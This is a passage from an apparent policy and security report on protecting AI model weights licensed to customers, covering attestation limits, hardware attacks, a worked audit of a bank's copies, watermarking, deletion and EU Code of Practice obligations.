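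Even with perfect hardware, an approved measurement would show only that the server is running the expected program, which may be badly written. The program could have a function for exporting the weights, or report that it has wiped its key while a copy is still in memory, and attestation would not detect either flaw. The provider therefore has to review the serving software as carefully as it chooses the hardware. The standard is also a preview that hasn't reached version 1.0, and the company that wrote it sells confidential computing.

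### When the customer owns the machine

It is much easier to keep out a remote administrator than an owner who can open the case. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives providers good reason to worry about the owner. Pogorelec reports that physical attacks on confidential computing chips are documented, and that OPAQUE points users to this research and does not claim to have solved the problem.

The memory of AI chips is one weak point. *CloakLM* explains that current chips control who may read this memory but do not encrypt it, because the chip has to read the weights for every answer and decrypting them each time would be too slow. Someone who can probe the hardware or bypass its built-in software may therefore recover readable weights. The protection also fails if any machine that runs part of the model is left unprotected.

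Another weakness is the secret key that a chip uses to sign attestations. An attacker who extracts this key can sign false attestations that the broker can't distinguish from genuine ones. The attacker could then get the decryption key for the weights on an unprotected machine. The chip maker can revoke a stolen signing key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

*CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights around the chip's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. This would help against a cloud company's technician with a probe, but much less against a customer, because the method depends on the server's operating system being trustworthy, and a customer may control the operating system on its own server.

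These attacks take skill, time and possession of the machine. A bank has little reason to take apart its own server to steal a model, and one employee would struggle to do it unnoticed. Sealing would therefore have been a good defence against the employee who leaked Mistral's model. It is much weaker against a customer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service, which may have all the skill and time it needs. Against such a customer, the provider has to rely on vetting its customers and inspecting the machines. Gekker and colleagues rank a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth priority in AI security, but the field still has to design and build it.

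### An illustrative audit

Suppose a bank has a plain licensed copy of a model with 200 billion weights, which takes up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each. It runs the model at two data centres and fine-tunes it on old customer complaints. Its engineers first retrain all the weights and save four checkpoints. They then get better results with adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves without altering the original file. To make the model run faster, they merge the best adapter with the original weights and install the merged model at both sites.

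If an auditor asked how many copies there were, the bank might well answer two, one for each site. A full list is longer:

| Copy | Number | Record the auditor asks for | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drive | 1 | Courier receipt, serial number, proof of return or wiping | Someone may have copied the drive first |
| Original model installed at each site | 2 | Registry entry, file hash, list of people with access | The hash identifies the file but can't show whether anyone copied it |
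| Backup of each site | 2 | Backup schedule, encryption settings, log of restored files | The backup software may keep older versions |
| Working copy for fine-tuning | 1 | Approval for the transfer, access log | Engineers need wide access to this machine |
| Fully retrained checkpoints | 4 | Training log with every save, parent model and deletion date | Their hashes differ from the original's, so a search for exact matches misses them |
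| Compressed version for tests | 1 | Record of the conversion | At four bits per weight it is 100 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive |
| Merged model installed at each site | 2 | Signed record naming the original and the adapter | Staff may think of it as the bank's own model |
| Adapters | 3 | Parent model, training data, owner | They are of little use without the original, but may reveal customer data |
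| Weights loaded in memory | Varies | Log of administrators' access | Administrators can usually read memory without confidential computing |

The bank therefore has 13 stored copies of the model, not counting the adapters. Any of them would be worth stealing, since even the retrained checkpoints contain most of what the provider paid to create.

The auditor should start with the bank's training, backup and purchasing records and only then compare them with its registry. An engineer who forgot to register a checkpoint probably didn't delete the training log where it appears. The auditor can also check the total size of the model files. Twelve full copies and one compressed copy take up about 4.9 terabytes, so if the auditor finds 5.3 terabytes, the bank probably has an unregistered copy.

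Derived models will be the hardest part. Cisco warns that each round of fine-tuning, compression or merging produces a new checkpoint whose relationship to its parent is poorly documented. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) found that developers make claims about a model's origin and training but rarely use cryptography to tie those claims to the file they describe. An auditor may therefore be unable to prove that a fine-tuned model's documentation belongs to the file on the disk.

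A sealed copy would make parts of this audit easier. The delivery drive and backups would contain only encrypted weights, and the broker's log would list the machines that had received a key. Fine-tuning would still be difficult, because the training software would have to encrypt each new checkpoint and give it its own manifest. If it saved them unencrypted, the bank would have four readable copies even though the original was sealed. OPAQUE's test suite includes checks on derived models, but they run on the same synthetic evidence as the rest.

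No accepted procedure for auditing customers' copies of model weights seems to exist yet. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies seventh in importance. A protocol designed for the developer's data centre wouldn't necessarily suit that of a customer such as a bank.

### Tools that block copying and tools that trace it

Sealing and ordinary access controls are the main tools for stopping someone from copying readable weights. The other tools providers and auditors use mostly identify a copy or help establish who was responsible for it.

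Signatures show whether anyone has changed a file. OpenSSF, a group that works on open-source software security, has a format that lists the hash of every file in a model package and puts one signature over the whole list, so changing any file makes the check fail. This protects the customer from a sabotaged model, but it doesn't protect the provider from theft, because a stolen copy also passes the check.

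A signed statement can still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) explains that a signature ties a claim to its author, and people who discover that the claim was false can trust that author less in future. If a bank signs a list of its copies and leaves one out, the provider can at least prove that the bank gave it a false list. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the bank has to sign each new version. In a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, Sharif proposes signing compressed weights as well as full ones and tying signing keys to particular installations.

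A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. An AI version can list the model, its parent model, its training data and its licence. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) tested how a cluster of servers could use one. The model and its documents crossed an air gap as one signed file, and the cluster blocked the model because of its licence, even though the signature was valid. Tan and colleagues propose a similar gate that would check signed evidence before a model enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. A bank could use such a gate to keep unregistered models off its own servers, but it wouldn't stop a thief from running a stolen model on a machine without the gate.

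**An identifying mark** is a pattern that the provider hides in each customer's copy. The provider can store each bit of the mark as a slight bias across a large group of weights, so that rounding or light fine-tuning is less likely to erase it. If the provider obtains a leaked file, it can use a secret key to read the mark and identify the customer who received that copy.

The mark needs more bits than it takes to tell customers apart. Ten bits give 1,024 possible values, enough for 1,000 customers to have different marks, but almost any unmarked model would then seem to match one of them. With 40 bits, the chance of an accidental match with any of the 1,000 falls to about one in a billion. Two customers who compared their copies could still find the differences and obscure the marks. To trace a leak to one of its teams, the bank would have to add its own marks, using a method that lets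 a second organisation add a mark without destroying the first.

Contractual audit rights let the provider find weak controls before a leak, and staff who expect an inspection may be more careful. The contract should entitle the provider to a list of every copy, including derived ones, and to send an independent auditor to both sites. It should also require the bank to report a suspected leak quickly, for example within 24 hours. These terms would make the Frontier Model Forum's general advice on licences much more specific, but they would not physically prevent an engineer from copying the weights to a portable drive.

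**Proof of deletion** is the weakest of these tools because nobody can prove that no copies remain. A certificate can show that a contractor shredded a particular drive, but not that the drive held the last copy. The best available method is to encrypt the weights from the start and later destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. This doesn't help with a copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, so the auditor still needs the log of who received the key.

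### Does the provider's duty follow the copy?

The EU's Code of Practice does not explicitly mention copies on a customer's servers, but its wording suggests that it covers them. It sets the objective of accountability over "all copies" of stored weights "across all devices and locations". It requires an "internal" registry for this purpose, but that word describes the registry rather than the places it lists.

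The duty ends only when the weights are made public or deleted, which supports this reading. Licensing a copy to a bank does neither, so the duty continues, even though the heading of the Code's measures refers to "unreleased" weights. The provider also can't end the duty by deleting its own files when it retires the model, because the bank still has the weights. A customer's proof that it has deleted its copy therefore has legal value to the provider, even though such proof is technically weak.

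The detailed measures are hard to apply when the provider doesn't control the machines. For example, it can't inspect a bank's data centre for intruders or run background checks on the bank's staff without the bank's agreement. The provider can use a contract, a sealed appliance or both as alternative measures. If it can't get adequate terms, it can keep the weights and offer the bank access through an interface.

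The Code is therefore better read as extending a signatory's security duty to copies held by customers, although no regulator or court appears to have confirmed this. The duty remains the provider's, because the bank hasn't signed the Code. The recitals encourage signatories to cooperate with licensees and downstream modifiers, including through agreements to share information. Signatories also promise to tell modifiers about channels for reporting serious incidents. But if the bank discovers a leak and doesn't tell the provider, the Code's five-day deadline for reporting it doesn't start.

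The AI Act doesn't specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else has modified it, for example by fine-tuning (Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs*, 2025). The European Commission has filled this gap by treating the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The bank in the example would be far below this threshold. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. Fine-tuning all 200 billion weights on a billion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, and the bank would have to do more than 8,000 times as much to become a provider. Very few customers will reach the threshold with a leading model.

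The bank has 13 copies and decides who can access them, but has no duty under the Code to protect them. The provider probably has that duty, but can carry it out only through the contract and the hardware. It is also unclear whether the provider's duty covers the bank's retrained checkpoints, which the provider did not make. It should, because they consist mostly of the provider's work and would be nearly as useful to a thief as the original weights.

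If a customer did cross the threshold with a model that has systemic risk, Article 55 could require the customer to protect the new model. The original provider would still have to protect the original weights, which the customer would probably still have. The threshold is a reasonable test of who should document a model's training, but a poor test of who should secure its weights, because a customer can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing power and copy the weights without any further training.

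### Privacy, lock-in and continuity

Many customers want a model on their own premises to keep their data from the provider. Kerner reports that this concern grew in 2026 after public disputes over what data OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had accessed and kept. These customers may dislike a sealed server that reports to a broker, or an audit that lets the provider's staff into their data centres.

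Privacy is a good reason to run the model locally, but it doesn't require the customer to be able to read the weights. The broker has to identify the requesting machine and the software it runs, but doesn't need access to anyone's questions. An independent auditor can check the copies without showing customer records to the provider. Customers have more reason to worry about running a program they can't examine next to their most sensitive data. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs models in Model Vault so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. Providers of sealed appliances could do the same without revealing the weights.

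Lock-in is a stronger objection. Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the server maker Oxide, believes companies want to own the machines that run their AI (Knight, 2026, *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute*). Oxide sells such machines, but his claim is plausible. A sealed model partly defeats the purpose of owning the server, because the customer still needs the provider's permission to run the model on it. Google's customers have to buy one exact configuration. An open standard such as the Weight Custody Manifest could let customers choose between several brokers, but the provider would still decide which hardware to trust.

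Sealing can also delay urgent repairs. If the bank fixes a flaw in the serving software, the measurement changes, and the broker won't release the key until the provider and the custodian approve the new version. Until then, the bank has to either run vulnerable software or switch the model off. A contract could require the provider to approve security fixes within a day, and providers that can't do this shouldn't sell sealed models for important services.

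The customer's last worry is that the model will stop working. The broker might fail, the provider might go bankrupt, or a government might order the provider to cut off foreign users. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, a customer with a plain copy of either could have kept it running, even if the law forbade it. A sealed copy would have stopped at its next renewal if the broker had followed the order.

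Providers can reduce this risk with a spare broker, a longer renewal period, or an independent custodian that keeps supplying keys if the provider goes out of business. But a longer renewal period gives a thief more time, and an extra broker gives attackers another target, so the terms should depend on what the model can do. A provider could reasonably allow a month between renewals for a model that summarises complaints and is little better than the free alternatives. For a model that can break into hardened networks, the provider should require daily or hourly renewal and refuse to supply plain copies. A customer that can't accept any remote cut-off can use an open-weight model, which it can run for as long as it likes.
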